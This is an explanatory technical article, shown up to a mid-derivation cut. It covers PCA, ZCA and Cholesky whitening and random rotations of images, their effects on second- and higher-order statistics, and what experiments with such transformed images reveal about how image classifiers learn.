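# Testing image classifiers with whitened and rotated images

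## Whitening, rescaling and rotating an image

Whitening a set of images removes the correlations between pixels and makes the images vary equally in every direction. Rotation rewrites each image in a different set of coordinates. Both began as ways of preparing data for statistical analysis and machine learning, and researchers also use them to study image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. A classifier relies on features, patterns of pixel values that it learns to respond to during training without a programmer specifying them. If a researcher alters one statistical property of the images and keeps the rest, a change in the classifier's accuracy is evidence about what its features depend on.

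"Rotation" here always means changing the axes in the space of all pixel values, not turning the picture on the page.

### Images as vectors

A grey-scale picture is a grid of brightness values. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list: 1,024 numbers for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 if each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, a textbook on the statistics of photographs and their bearing on vision, treat such a list as a vector, a single point in a space with one axis per pixel. The order of scanning makes no difference to the statistics. (The list does not record which pixels were neighbours, so a learning algorithm must get that from the statistics of many images or from its own design.)

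A rotation multiplies this vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I. Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. The rotation preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two, and so the distance between any two images. For an image with only two pixels, one rotation replaces the pixel values (left, right) with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, so (1.0, 0.8) becomes (1.27, 0.14). Multiplying by Qᵀ recovers the original image, so no information is lost.

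Orthogonal matrices include reflections and reorderings of the pixels as well as proper rotations, but people usually call all of them "rotations". A 90-degree turn of a square image is one of the reorderings. It is a very unusual case, because a typical orthogonal matrix mixes every pixel into every new coordinate.

### Covariance and principal components

Averaging each pixel over a set of images gives the mean image. Subtracting the mean image from every image centres the data, and from here on x stands for a centred image. The variance of a pixel is then the average of its squared value, and the covariance of two pixels is the average of their product. The covariance is large and positive when the two pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

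The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels off the diagonal. For 1,024 pixels, it contains 1,024 variances and 523,776 distinct covariances. In photographs of ordinary scenes, many of the covariances are large because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours.

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction u that the matrix stretches without turning: Σu = λu, and the stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix always has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. With these as the columns of a matrix U, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the decomposition reads

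Σ = U Λ Uᵀ.

The eigenvectors, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the principal components. The first is the direction along which the images vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The coordinates of an image along these axes are y = Uᵀx. They are uncorrelated because their covariance matrix is UᵀΣU = Λ, which is diagonal.

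In photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends, to a good approximation, only on the distance between them. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are sinusoids, so the principal components look like stripes of varying fineness. Broad stripes come first and fine ones last, since the variance falls off roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. Later components are poorly determined individually, because many directions have almost the same variance and any two perpendicular mixtures of two such directions serve equally well. The same book shows the hundredth component of 32-by-32 patches, computed from ten different random samples, and the ten patterns visibly differ. The subspace that the first n components span together remains stable, however.

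### Whitening in three steps

A whitening map is a matrix W for which the covariance matrix of Wx is the identity, so every coordinate of Wx has variance 1 and every pair of coordinates has covariance 0. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, dividing each pixel by its own standard deviation gives unit variances but leaves the correlations in place. The pixels therefore need a change of axes before rescaling.

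The first step rotates the image into its principal components, y = Uᵀx. The second divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, sᵢ = yᵢ/√λᵢ. The data are now white, and stopping here gives PCA whitening (from principal component analysis):

W = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ.

An optional third step rotates the result again. Rotating by U undoes the first step and returns to pixel coordinates, which gives ZCA whitening:

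W = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2).

ZCA stands for zero-phase component analysis, a name that Kessy and colleagues trace to Bell and Sejnowski in 1997. The term "zero-phase" fits because each striped, sinusoidal component of the photograph stays where it was and changes only in strength.

The third step could have used any rotation. If s is white and Q is orthogonal, the covariance matrix of Qs is Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I, so Qs is white too. Conversely, any whitening matrix W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so it has the form QΣ^(−1/2) for some orthogonal Q. Whitening therefore fixes the scale of the data but does not determine which axes to use.

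Anyone who wants a particular set of axes has to add a further requirement. For ZCA the requirement is closeness to the original. Kessy and colleagues write the average squared distance between whitened and original images, in d dimensions, as

d − 2 tr(QΣ^(1/2)) + tr(Σ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the middle term depends on Q. Seen from the eigenvector axes, its trace is a sum of the terms √λᵢ Bᵢᵢ, where B = UᵀQU is again orthogonal. No diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the sum is largest, and the distance smallest, when B is the identity, which makes Q the identity as well. ZCA whitening is the unique winner. PCA whitening wins on another criterion, that of packing as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates. This is useful for compression and of little help to anyone who wants to look at the picture.

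### Two pixels, worked through

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are the normalised sum (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.9, and the normalised difference (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.1. The variance in overall brightness is therefore nineteen times the variance in contrast between the two pixels.

The centred image (1.0, 0.8) has principal-component coordinates 1.27 and 0.14. Dividing these by √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 gives the PCA-whitened image, (0.92, 0.45). Its two numbers measure brightness and contrast, rather than the values of the left and right pixels. Rotating back gives the ZCA-whitened image, about (0.97, 0.34). Whitening has increased the difference between the pixels from 0.20 to 0.63, a factor of 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16, and reduced their sum from 1.80 to 1.31.

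The ZCA whitening matrix here multiplies each pixel by 1.94 and subtracts 1.22 times its neighbour. Hyvärinen and colleagues find the same structure on a larger scale when they compute the matrix from photographs. Each row of the ZCA matrix is a small filter with a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, and the rows differ only in the filter's position.

Cholesky whitening, a third method, clearly shows that the choice of axes is free. It uses a triangular matrix that leaves the second pixel of the pair unchanged and replaces the first with the part that cannot be predicted from the second, rescaled to unit variance. The first pixel becomes (1.0 − 0.9 × 0.8)/√0.19 ≈ 0.64, so the result is (0.64, 0.80). All three whitened versions have the same length, 1.03, as expected if they differ only by a rotation.

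| Treatment | (1.0, 0.8) becomes | Correlation left | Average squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.00, 0.80) | 0.90 | 0 |
| PCA whitening | (0.92, 0.45) | 0 | 2.50 |
| Cholesky whitening | (0.64, 0.80) | 0 | 1.13 |
| ZCA whitening | (0.97, 0.34) | 0 | 0.61 |
| ZCA with 0.1 added to the eigenvalues | (0.86, 0.41) | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The distance for PCA whitening depends on the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and different software packages return different signs. Flipping the sign of the contrast axis changes the image to (0.92, −0.45) and reduces the average distance to 1.60.

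### Partial whitening

The last row of the table is a compromise. Full whitening multiplies each direction by 1/√λ, so a direction with variance 0.0001 is scaled up 100 times, whether it contains picture content or camera noise. In photographs, the directions with the least variance are the finest stripes, where noise makes up a large share of the variation.

One remedy adds a constant ε to every eigenvalue before taking the root:

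W = U (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ.

Adding ε to each eigenvalue prevents any direction from being scaled up by more than 1/√ε. A direction with eigenvalue λ ends with variance λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 when λ is much larger than ε and close to 0 when λ is much smaller. With ε = 0.1, the eigenvalues of the two-pixel example become 2.0 and 0.2, and the image (1.0, 0.8) maps to about (0.86, 0.41). The difference between the pixels rises to 0.45, compared with 0.63 without ε. The brightness direction ends with variance 0.95 and the contrast direction with 0.5, so the pixels still have a correlation of 0.31.

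*Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) applies the formula to images and describes ε as a low-pass filter, which reduces fine detail. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) applies it, under the name Soft-ZCA, to the numerical representations behind a search engine for computer code. *Phase synchrony facilitates binding and segmentation of natural images*, a simulation study with street photographs, sets ε to 0.1, as in the example above. The effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the pixel values. Variances are 65,025 times as large when pixels run from 0 to 255 as when the same pixels run from 0 to 1, so an ε that damps a good part of the spectrum on the 0-to-1 scale has almost no effect on the 0-to-255 scale.

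The other remedy is to drop the faint components. Hyvärinen and colleagues usually keep the first quarter of the components, partly to save computation and partly because the pixel grid distorts the finest patterns. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, a study of neurons in the visual cortex, used 144-pixel patches and whitened only 50 of the 144 directions.

A thousand centred images with 3,072 values each can vary in at most 999 directions, so the remaining eigenvalues are zero and the scaling factor 1/√λ is undefined for them. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, therefore define whitening as any linear map that turns the non-zero eigenvalues into ones and leaves the zeros unchanged. In some experiments they added a small constant, and in others they set the scaling factor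 for the zero-eigenvalue directions to 1. Images described as "whitened" in two papers may thus retain quite different amounts of correlation, and only full whitening supports the claim that none remains.

### What lies beyond the covariance

The mean and the covariance are the first two levels of a longer description. A moment of order k is the average, over all images, of a product of k coordinates, with repeats allowed. Moments overlap: a large variance by itself produces a large fourth moment. Cumulants remove the overlap by subtracting what the lower orders already account for. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. For four centred coordinates a, b, c and d, with E for the average, the fourth is

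E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc].

The fourth-order cumulant of four variables reduces to E[s⁴] − 3, the excess kurtosis, when all four are the same variable s with mean 0 and variance 1. For a Gaussian (the bell curve), the excess kurtosis is zero, as are all other cumulants of third order and above. In the literature on images, "higher-order statistics" means these cumulants or other measures of properties that the mean and covariance don't determine.

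Two variables can have the same mean and variance but differ in their fourth-order statistics. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis −2. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider a variable that is 0 four times out of five and otherwise ±√5, which has the same mean and variance but excess kurtosis +2. Its kurtosis is high because it is sparse, meaning that it is mostly near zero and occasionally takes a large value. Oriented edge detectors respond to photographs in this way. However, kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in data of unit variance, a single value of 10 among a thousand raises it to 7 or more.

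Higher-order statistics can also help choose the axes, which whitening leaves undetermined. White Gaussian data form a cloud that is the same in every direction, so they provide no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. Photographs are far from Gaussian, and their cloud stays uneven after whitening. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with two independent sparse variables, whose scatter plot is a four-pointed star along the axes. Mixing the two variables skews the star. PCA whitening restores its shape but not its orientation. No method that uses covariances alone could do better, because n coordinates have only n(n + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the n² unknown coefficients of the mixing. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the missing rotation by searching for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

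### Axes in common use

Most experiments use one of a few bases (a basis is a complete set of axes). Cameras produce images in the pixel basis, and most classifiers receive them in it. Principal components are computed from the covariance matrix, so they differ from one collection of images to another. The Fourier basis consists of sinusoids and resembles the principal components of photographs, for the reason given above, but it is fixed in advance and needs no data. Wavelets are also fixed in advance. Each is a ripple confined to one part of the image, and a full set covers many positions and sizes.

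A random basis is a useful control because it has no relation to the content of pictures. A computer can produce one by filling a matrix with random numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of unit length. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compared random axes of this kind with principal and independent components on colour photographs. Only the ICA patterns were both localised and selective for orientation, but they had no clear advantage in removing redundancy from the images, so a basis can look meaningful to a person without being a much more efficient code.

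### Two ways to test a classifier

Experimenters use these transformations in two different designs. In one, they train a new classifier from the beginning on transformed images and then test it on images transformed by the same map. Wadia and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and with handwritten digits. In their basic set-up they drew subsets of many sizes, made three copies of each, whitened two of the copies, and trained the same kind of model with the same algorithm and stopping rule on all three. (The models that learned from whitened copies generally did worse on new images.)

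This kind of experiment tests what a learning procedure can extract from images with given statistics. Rotation and full whitening can be reversed with the matrix that was applied, so each image keeps its content if no components were dropped. Any drop in accuracy must then come from how the procedure uses its input. Whitening does, however, remove the original covariance of the image collection, and a procedure given only the whitened images cannot reconstruct it.

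The alternative is to leave a trained classifier unchanged and show it edited images. An experimenter might rotate a photograph into its principal components, alter some of the coordinates, rotate back to pixels and record whether the classifier's answer changes. This tests which properties the features of that particular network rely on. However, an edited image may resemble nothing in the training set, and the classifier may fail for that reason rather than because the edit removed something it used.

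The two designs can give different results for the same transformation. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs may fail on whitened ones, while a new network with the same architecture learns to classify the whitened ones easily. The whitened images would then contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but the first network would have learned features that could not capture it.

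## What the transformed images show and which statistics change

Most ZCA-whitened photographs are still recognisable. Objects stay where they were and have sharper outlines, while the smooth areas between them turn grey and grainy. PCA-whitened versions of the same photographs look like television static, as do versions whitened in randomly chosen axes. All three versions are white and differ only by a rotation, so the look of a transformed image is a poor guide to its statistics.

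### The falling spectrum

In the Fourier basis, a picture is a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has a frequency f (the number of cycles that fit across the picture), an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bars). The variance in photographs falls roughly as 1/f², so the typical amplitude falls roughly as 1/f. Hyvärinen and colleagues connect the power spectrum, which records the squared amplitudes, with the covariances of the pixels. When the covariance of two pixels depends only on their separation, the spectrum and the covariances determine each other.

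Whitening divides each pattern by its standard deviation, which multiplies the pattern at frequency f by roughly f. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture, the finest vertical stripes have 16 cycles, so whitening amplifies them 16 times as much as a pattern with one cycle. Fine patterns also far outnumber coarse ones. If the spectrum is exactly 1/f², patterns with more than eight cycles make up about 81% of the directions in such a picture but only about a quarter of the variance. Whitening raises their share of the variance to 81%.

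Whitening amplifies fine patterns, along with camera noise that is equally strong at every frequency. Noise that accounts for 1% of the variance before whitening accounts for about 3% afterwards. In a patch of clear sky, which has almost no fine detail, most of what a viewer sees is noise.

Outlines sharpen for a related reason. A step from dark to light contains every frequency, with amplitudes that fall as 1/f and phases that line up at the step. Multiplying each amplitude by f makes them all equal. The step becomes a thin dark line beside a thin bright one, and each line fades in inverse proportion to the distance from the edge, so the interior of a uniform object moves towards mid-grey.

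Whitening also changes the colours. The red, green and blue values of a pixel mostly rise and fall together, so overall brightness has a large variance and the differences between the colours have a small one. Whitening makes these variances equal, which exaggerates the colour differences. Wadia and colleagues print CIFAR-10 pictures before and after ZCA whitening, and the whitened versions keep both their spatial and their colour structure.

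A whitening matrix works only for the kind of picture it was computed from. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, compared ways of coding scenes with trees, rocks and bushes, and argued that the efficiency of an image code is meaningful only relative to the images it is likely to be used on. Similarly, a matrix computed from photographs will not whiten line drawings. Even for photographs, it flattens only the collection's average spectrum, so a picture with more fine detail than average still has more than average after whitening.

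### Why the layout survives

ZCA whitening hardly changes the phases, as the name "zero-phase" implies. A pattern with amplitude a and phase φ has the Fourier coefficient a·exp(iφ). When the principal components are exact sinusoids, Σ^(−1/2) multiplies this coefficient by the positive number 1/√λ, which leaves φ unchanged. In real collections the phases shift slightly, because images have borders and because covariances differ between the centre and the edges when most photographs have their subject in the middle.

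Phase matters more than amplitude for recognising a picture. Oppenheim and Lim showed this in 1981 by combining the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. Viewers of the hybrid see the picture the phases came from.

PCA whitening uses the same scaling factors but leaves the result in principal-component coordinates. Each frequency has, roughly, a cosine component and a sine component with similar variances, and the phase of the stripes determines how much of each is present. When software displays the coordinates as a pixel grid, these two values set the brightness of two pixels, and the stripes are no longer visible. A viewer would need the matrix U to turn the values back into a pattern.

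A random rotation scrambles the picture even more thoroughly. Multiplying a single picture x by a uniformly random orthogonal matrix Q keeps its length but makes its direction uniformly random, so a viewer who sees only Qx can learn only the overall contrast. A viewer who sees several pictures rotated by the same Q can also tell which are similar, because Q preserves distances and similar photographs produce similar static. The strongest principal component of unwhitened photographs is close to overall brightness, and the rotation turns it into one fixed speckle pattern, positive in bright pictures and negative in dark ones. Whitening before the rotation reduces this pattern's variance to that of every other pattern.

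### How a linear map acts on each order

If y = Ax, the covariance matrix of y is AΣAᵀ. The matrix A enters twice, once for each index of the covariance. Higher orders follow the same rule. The cumulants of order p form a tensor, a table with p indices, in which the entry κ(j₁, …, jₚ) belongs to the coordinates numbered j₁ to jₚ. Under the map A,

κ_y(i₁, …, iₚ) = Σ A(i₁, j₁) ··· A(iₚ, jₚ) κ_x(j₁, …, jₚ),

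where the sum runs over all values of j₁ to jₚ.

The rule follows from the function K_x(t) = log E[exp(tᵀx)], whose terms of degree p in t have the cumulants of order p as coefficients, apart from factorials. Because tᵀAx = (Aᵀt)ᵀx, the function for y is K_y(t) = K_x(Aᵀt). Replacing t by Aᵀt preserves the degree of each term, so the cumulants of y of a given order depend only on the cumulants of x of the same order. Given the whitening matrix, the fourth-order cumulants of the whitened images therefore depend only on those of the original images. An invertible linear map keeps a Gaussian collection Gaussian and cannot make a non-Gaussian one Gaussian.

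Wadia and colleagues mention that people often whiten data because removing second-order statistics can encourage a model to concentrate on higher-order ones. Whitening multiplies the fourth-order cumulant tensor by the whitening matrix once along each of its four indices, which generally changes the tensor's individual entries. The stronger claim people sometimes make, that whitening leaves the higher-order statistics untouched, is therefore wrong if it refers to the cumulants themselves.

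The pair of pixels with correlation 0.9 from the previous section gives a simple example. Suppose the pixels are mixtures of two independent variables s₁ and s₂ with Laplace distributions (a sharp peak with an exponential tail on each side), each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis 3. Let the mixing matrix be Σ^(1/2). Each pixel is then 0.847 times one variable plus 0.531 times the other, and its excess kurtosis is

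3 × (0.847⁴ + 0.531⁴) ≈ 1.79.

ZCA whitening undoes the mixing and returns s₁ and s₂, each with excess kurtosis 3. PCA whitening produces (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, whose excess kurtosis is 3 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.5. ZCA whitening therefore raises the kurtosis of each coordinate of this data, while PCA whitening lowers it.

### Kurtosis and the choice of axes

ZCA and PCA whitening differ here by a 45-degree rotation (and possibly a change of sign). At any other angle θ from the axis of s₁, the excess kurtosis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which lies between 1.5 and 3. The drop is larger in more dimensions. For d independent Laplace variables, the excess kurtosis along a randomly chosen direction averages 9/(d + 2). With 3,072 pixel values this is 0.003, so a histogram of one randomly rotated coordinate would look Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables is close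 to Gaussian if none of them dominates.

The rotation preserves the non-Gaussian structure but moves some of it from the individual coordinates to the relation between them. At 45 degrees the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but their squares have a covariance of 1.5, whereas the squares of s₁ and s₂ have a covariance of zero. The fourth-order tensor has two non-zero entries before the rotation, both equal to 3, and eight afterwards, all equal to 1.5. The sum of the squared entries is 18 in both cases.

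Other white distributions have the same kurtosis in every direction. One example is a Gaussian vector with independent coordinates of variance 1, multiplied by a random scale whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Images that differ in contrast behave a little like this. Each coordinate of the scaled vector has variance 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5. Its fourth moment is 3 × (0.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 3.75, so its excess kurtosis is 0.75. Rotating the Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, and the scale multiplies all coordinates equally, so the excess kurtosis is 0.75 in every basis.

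A distribution like this, which looks the same from every direction, is called spherical. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent. A large value in one makes the larger scale more probable, which makes large values in the others more probable too. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, show why no rotation can remove this dependence. The density of spherical data depends only on the length of the vector, which rotation preserves, so the coordinates are equally dependent whichever axes are used. The Gaussian is the only spherical distribution with independent coordinates.

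### Statistics that survive every invertible map

Some summaries of the higher orders do not depend on the axes or on the scaling. The best known are Mardia's skewness and kurtosis, which generalise the one-variable measures to many variables. For centred data with covariance matrix Σ, they are

skewness = E[(xᵀΣ⁻¹x′)³] and kurtosis = E[(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)²],

where x′ is a second, independent draw from the same distribution. Replacing x by Ax replaces Σ⁻¹ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel. Both quantities are therefore affine invariants, meaning that neither a shift nor an invertible linear map changes them. A Gaussian in d dimensions has Mardia skewness 0 and Mardia kurtosis d(d + 2).

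| Two coordinates | Correlation | Excess kurtosis of each | Mardia's kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, any axes | any | 0 | 8 |
| Laplace mixture, original pixels | 0.9 | 1.79 | 14 |
| Laplace mixture, ZCA-whitened | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Laplace mixture, PCA-whitened | 0 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Gaussian with random scale, any white axes | 0 | 0.75 | 10 |

Partial whitening by adding a constant to the eigenvalues leaves some correlation, but it is also invertible, so it preserves Mardia's measures. Dropping components is not invertible and can change these measures.

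Estimating these invariants requires many more images than dimensions. When n images are in general position in at least n − 1 dimensions, full whitening puts every image at the same distance from the mean, so the sample version of Mardia's kurtosis is (n − 1)² whatever the images contain.

### Photographs between the two cases

Researchers have tested whether photographs resemble the independent Laplace variables or the Gaussian with a random scale. One measure they use is the multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies (uncertainties in bits) of the separate coordinates minus the entropy of the whole vector. It is zero only when the coordinates are independent. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so choosing better axes can reduce the multi-information only by reducing the sum of the separate entropies.

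*Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) estimates how much different transforms, including PCA, ZCA, a random whitening basis and ICA, reduce multi-information in patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. The reductions from all the methods that remove correlations were within 5% of one another, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

*Natural Image Coding in V1* tested the same colour images on which other researchers had reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA. On colour patches of 7 by 7 pixels, whitening in random axes reduced the multi-information by 4.07 bits per coordinate. ICA removed a further 0.13 bits, or 3.20% of its total reduction. On grey patches, whitening removed 3.13 bits and ICA a further 0.08 bits, or 2.39% of its total reduction.

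The gain might be this small because whitened photographs are almost Gaussian, with little dependence left to remove, or because they are far from Gaussian in a way that no rotation can fix. The shapes of the individual coordinates' histograms favour the second explanation. *Natural Image Coding in V1* describes each histogram by an exponent that is 2 for a Gaussian, 1 for a Laplace distribution, and smaller for heavier tails. On colour patches, the average exponent was 1.04 in random axes and 0.77 in ICA axes, which in that family of curves corresponds to an excess kurtosis of about 2.7 and 6. If the 144 ICA coordinates were independent, a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.12 rather than 2.7.

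The same study tested this by shuffling each ICA coordinate separately among the patches, which keeps each coordinate's histogram but breaks the dependence between coordinates. In random axes, the shuffled data were almost exactly Gaussian. The entropy of a coordinate was 0.001 bits below the Gaussian value, compared with about 0.1 bits below for the real patches. The heavy tails in random axes therefore come from dependence among the ICA coordinates.

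A spherical model described the patches better than ICA did, as measured by average log-loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to new patches. The spherical model has two parameters, which set the distribution of the whitened vector's length, while the ICA model has more than 10,000.

| Model of the whitened patches | Log-loss, colour (bits per coordinate) | Log-loss, grey (bits per coordinate) |
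|---|---|---|
| Independent coordinates in random axes | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Independent coordinates in ICA axes | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherical | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Photographs are not exactly spherical, however. A spherical distribution has the same kurtosis along every axis, but photographs have higher kurtosis along ICA axes than along random ones. *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997) likewise reports that ICA filters give more kurtotic outputs than PCA or ZCA filters.

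The distance between pixels also matters. Lyu and Simoncelli took grey photographs, subtracted the local average brightness, and applied ICA to pairs of points at each of several separations. They then made a spherical version of the resulting data by giving every pair a random direction, and an independent version by drawing the two coordinates independently. The kurtosis was nearly constant in all directions for adjacent points, as in the spherical version, but varied with direction for points 32 pixels apart, much as in the independent version.

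The comparison was repeated on square blocks with sides of 3 to 15 pixels, with kurtosis measured along at least 900,000 random directions for each size. The average kurtosis was close to that of the spherical version and well above that of the independent version. The values varied somewhat more than sampling error could explain, so the blocks were only approximately spherical.

Radial Gaussianization, a nonlinear correction, led to the same conclusion. It changes only the length of each whitened vector, so that the lengths have the distribution they would have in Gaussian data. For pairs fewer than 16 pixels apart, it removed nearly all the multi-information, whereas PCA removed about 20% at small separations and ICA removed only slightly more. At larger separations, the correction could increase the dependence.

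Small patches therefore behave much like the Gaussian with a random scale, while distant points are closer to independent. This is probably because contrast varies from place to place. In a shadow or on a uniform wall, all the local filters respond weakly. A 32-by-32 image is large enough to show both patterns. Much of the higher-order structure in small patches is variation in the length of the whitened vector, and any rotation preserves that length.

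None of these measurements used class labels, so a statistic that accounts for 3% of the redundancy in photographs might still be the one that separates cats from dogs.

### Whitening all classes together

Experimenters usually compute one whitening matrix from all the images, whatever their class. Let class c make up a fraction π_c of the images and have mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. With the overall mean at zero, the covariance matrix of the whole collection is

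Σ = Σ_c-average + M,

where Σ_c-average is the sum of π_cΣ_c over the classes, and M is the sum of π_cμ_cμ_cᵀ. Pooled whitening makes this total equal to the identity. It does not make the class means equal, and it does not make the class covariances equal.

The simplest case has one coordinate and two equally common Gaussian classes, with means +1 and −1 and variance 1 within each class. The best rule assigns positive values to one class and negative values to the other, and is right 84.1% of the time. The total variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so whitening divides every value by √2. The means become ±0.707 and the standard deviation within each class 0.707. Each mean is still one standard deviation from the boundary, so the best accuracy is still 84.1%. Any invertible map leaves the best accuracy unchanged, since a classifier could begin by reversing the map.

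Each class in this example is exactly Gaussian, but the pooled data have an excess kurtosis of −0.5, only because the two class means differ. The term "higher-order statistics" can therefore refer to the pooled data or to each class, and a difference in class means affects these statistics only for the pooled data.

Differences in covariance between classes also remain after pooled whitening. For example, the Gaussian with a random scale can be split into two classes with variances 0.5 and 1.5. The pooled data are already white and both class means are zero, but a rule that compares the squared value with 0.82 classifies 63.0% of cases correctly. With 100 coordinates that share the same scale, the equivalent rule for the squared length is right more than 99.9% of the time, using only the second-order statistics of the classes.

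The same can happen with photographs. If pictures of forests have more fine detail than pictures of skies, they still have more after whitening flattens the average spectrum of the two classes combined. A classifier that succeeds on whitened photographs may therefore be using differences between the classes in mean or covariance, so its success does not prove that it uses higher-order statistics.

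### Whitening each class separately

To remove these differences, an experimenter can whiten each class with its own mean and covariance:

z = Σ_c^(−1/2)(x − μ_c).

Every class then has mean zero and the identity as its covariance matrix. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) applies this operation to power-grid calculations, with a separate whitening map for each grid layout. Jolotia and Pareek note that any remaining difference between two layouts must lie in the third and higher moments. In their experiments, also correcting the third moments did not improve accuracy further, but this result may not carry over to photographs.

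Separate whitening makes the two Gaussian examples above impossible to classify, because both classes become the same distribution. A higher-order difference survives whitening. For example, one class could consist of two independent Laplace variables and the other of the same variables rotated by 45 degrees. Both classes are already white. The best rule chooses the class whose axes are closer to the direction of the data point, and it is right with probability 2 − √2, about 58.6%.

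| Difference between the classes | Best accuracy, original data | After pooled whitening | After separate whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of +1 and −1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50% |
| Variances of 0.5 and 1.5 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 50% |
| Laplace axes at 0 and 45 degrees | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

The last figure assumes ZCA whitening. A whitened class stays white under any rotation, so a different rotation for one class could align the two sets of Laplace axes and erase the difference. PCA whitening creates the opposite problem with photographs, because each class gets its own principal components and the same coordinate measures different patterns in different classes. ZCA avoids this by returning every class to the pixel basis. Jolotia and Pareek choose ZCA for a similar reason, to keep voltages, angles and power outputs in their own places in the vector.

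Separate whitening also can't be used as ordinary preprocessing, because it requires the label of every image, including those the classifier is supposed to label. It is useful only for building experimental data, as is the related method of editing one class to match the mean and covariance of another.

Estimation error also affects whitening each class separately. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 values per image, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class whitens those images exactly but fits new ones badly. For Gaussian data, new images from the same class would have an average variance of about 2.6 per direction after whitening, instead of 1. With a single matrix computed from all 50,000 training images, the average would be about 1.07.

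## Which learning algorithms can notice a change of basis

Rotation and full whitening are reversible, so neither changes the best possible accuracy. But a classifier trained on whitened images can do worse on new images than the same classifier trained on the originals, because the learning algorithm has to find a rule from a limited number of examples. Its search may depend on the choice of axes or on the scale of the data along each axis.

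The theory mostly concerns neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. The first layer computes weighted sums of the pixel values, and later layers apply further weights and nonlinear functions to those sums. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training images. The first layer is fully connected if each of its sums has a separate weight for every pixel.

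### Rotation preserves inner products

Let the columns of a matrix X be n images with d pixel values each. The sample Gram matrix K = XᵀX contains the inner product of every pair of images, with the squared length of each image on the diagonal. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates all the images, the new Gram matrix is

(QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX = K.

For example, the two-pixel images a = (1.0, 0.8) and b = (0.6, −0.2) have squared lengths 1.64 and 0.40 and inner product 0.44. In principal-component coordinates the images become (1.27, 0.14) and (0.28, 0.57), and all three numbers stay the same apart from rounding.

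Conversely, two sets of images with the same K differ only by an orthogonal map, so K determines everything about a set of images except its orientation. K has a separate entry for each pair of images, whereas the covariance matrix averages over the images, so higher-order statistics can be recovered from K up to a rotation. Wadia and colleagues call K a second moment matrix, which can give the wrong impression that it contains only second-order statistics.

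### Why training depends only on K

Wadia and colleagues prove that a network trained by gradient descent can use the pixel values only through K if its first layer is fully connected and that layer's starting weights are isotropic (any rotation of them is equally probable). The later layers can have any structure, and the loss can be any differentiable function.

The proof follows the sums that the first layer computes. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, these sums are Z = WX, with one column per image. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is GXᵀ, so a step of size η changes the weights to

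W − ηGXᵀ.

Multiplying by X shows what happens to the sums for the training images:

Z becomes Z − ηGXᵀX = Z − ηGK.

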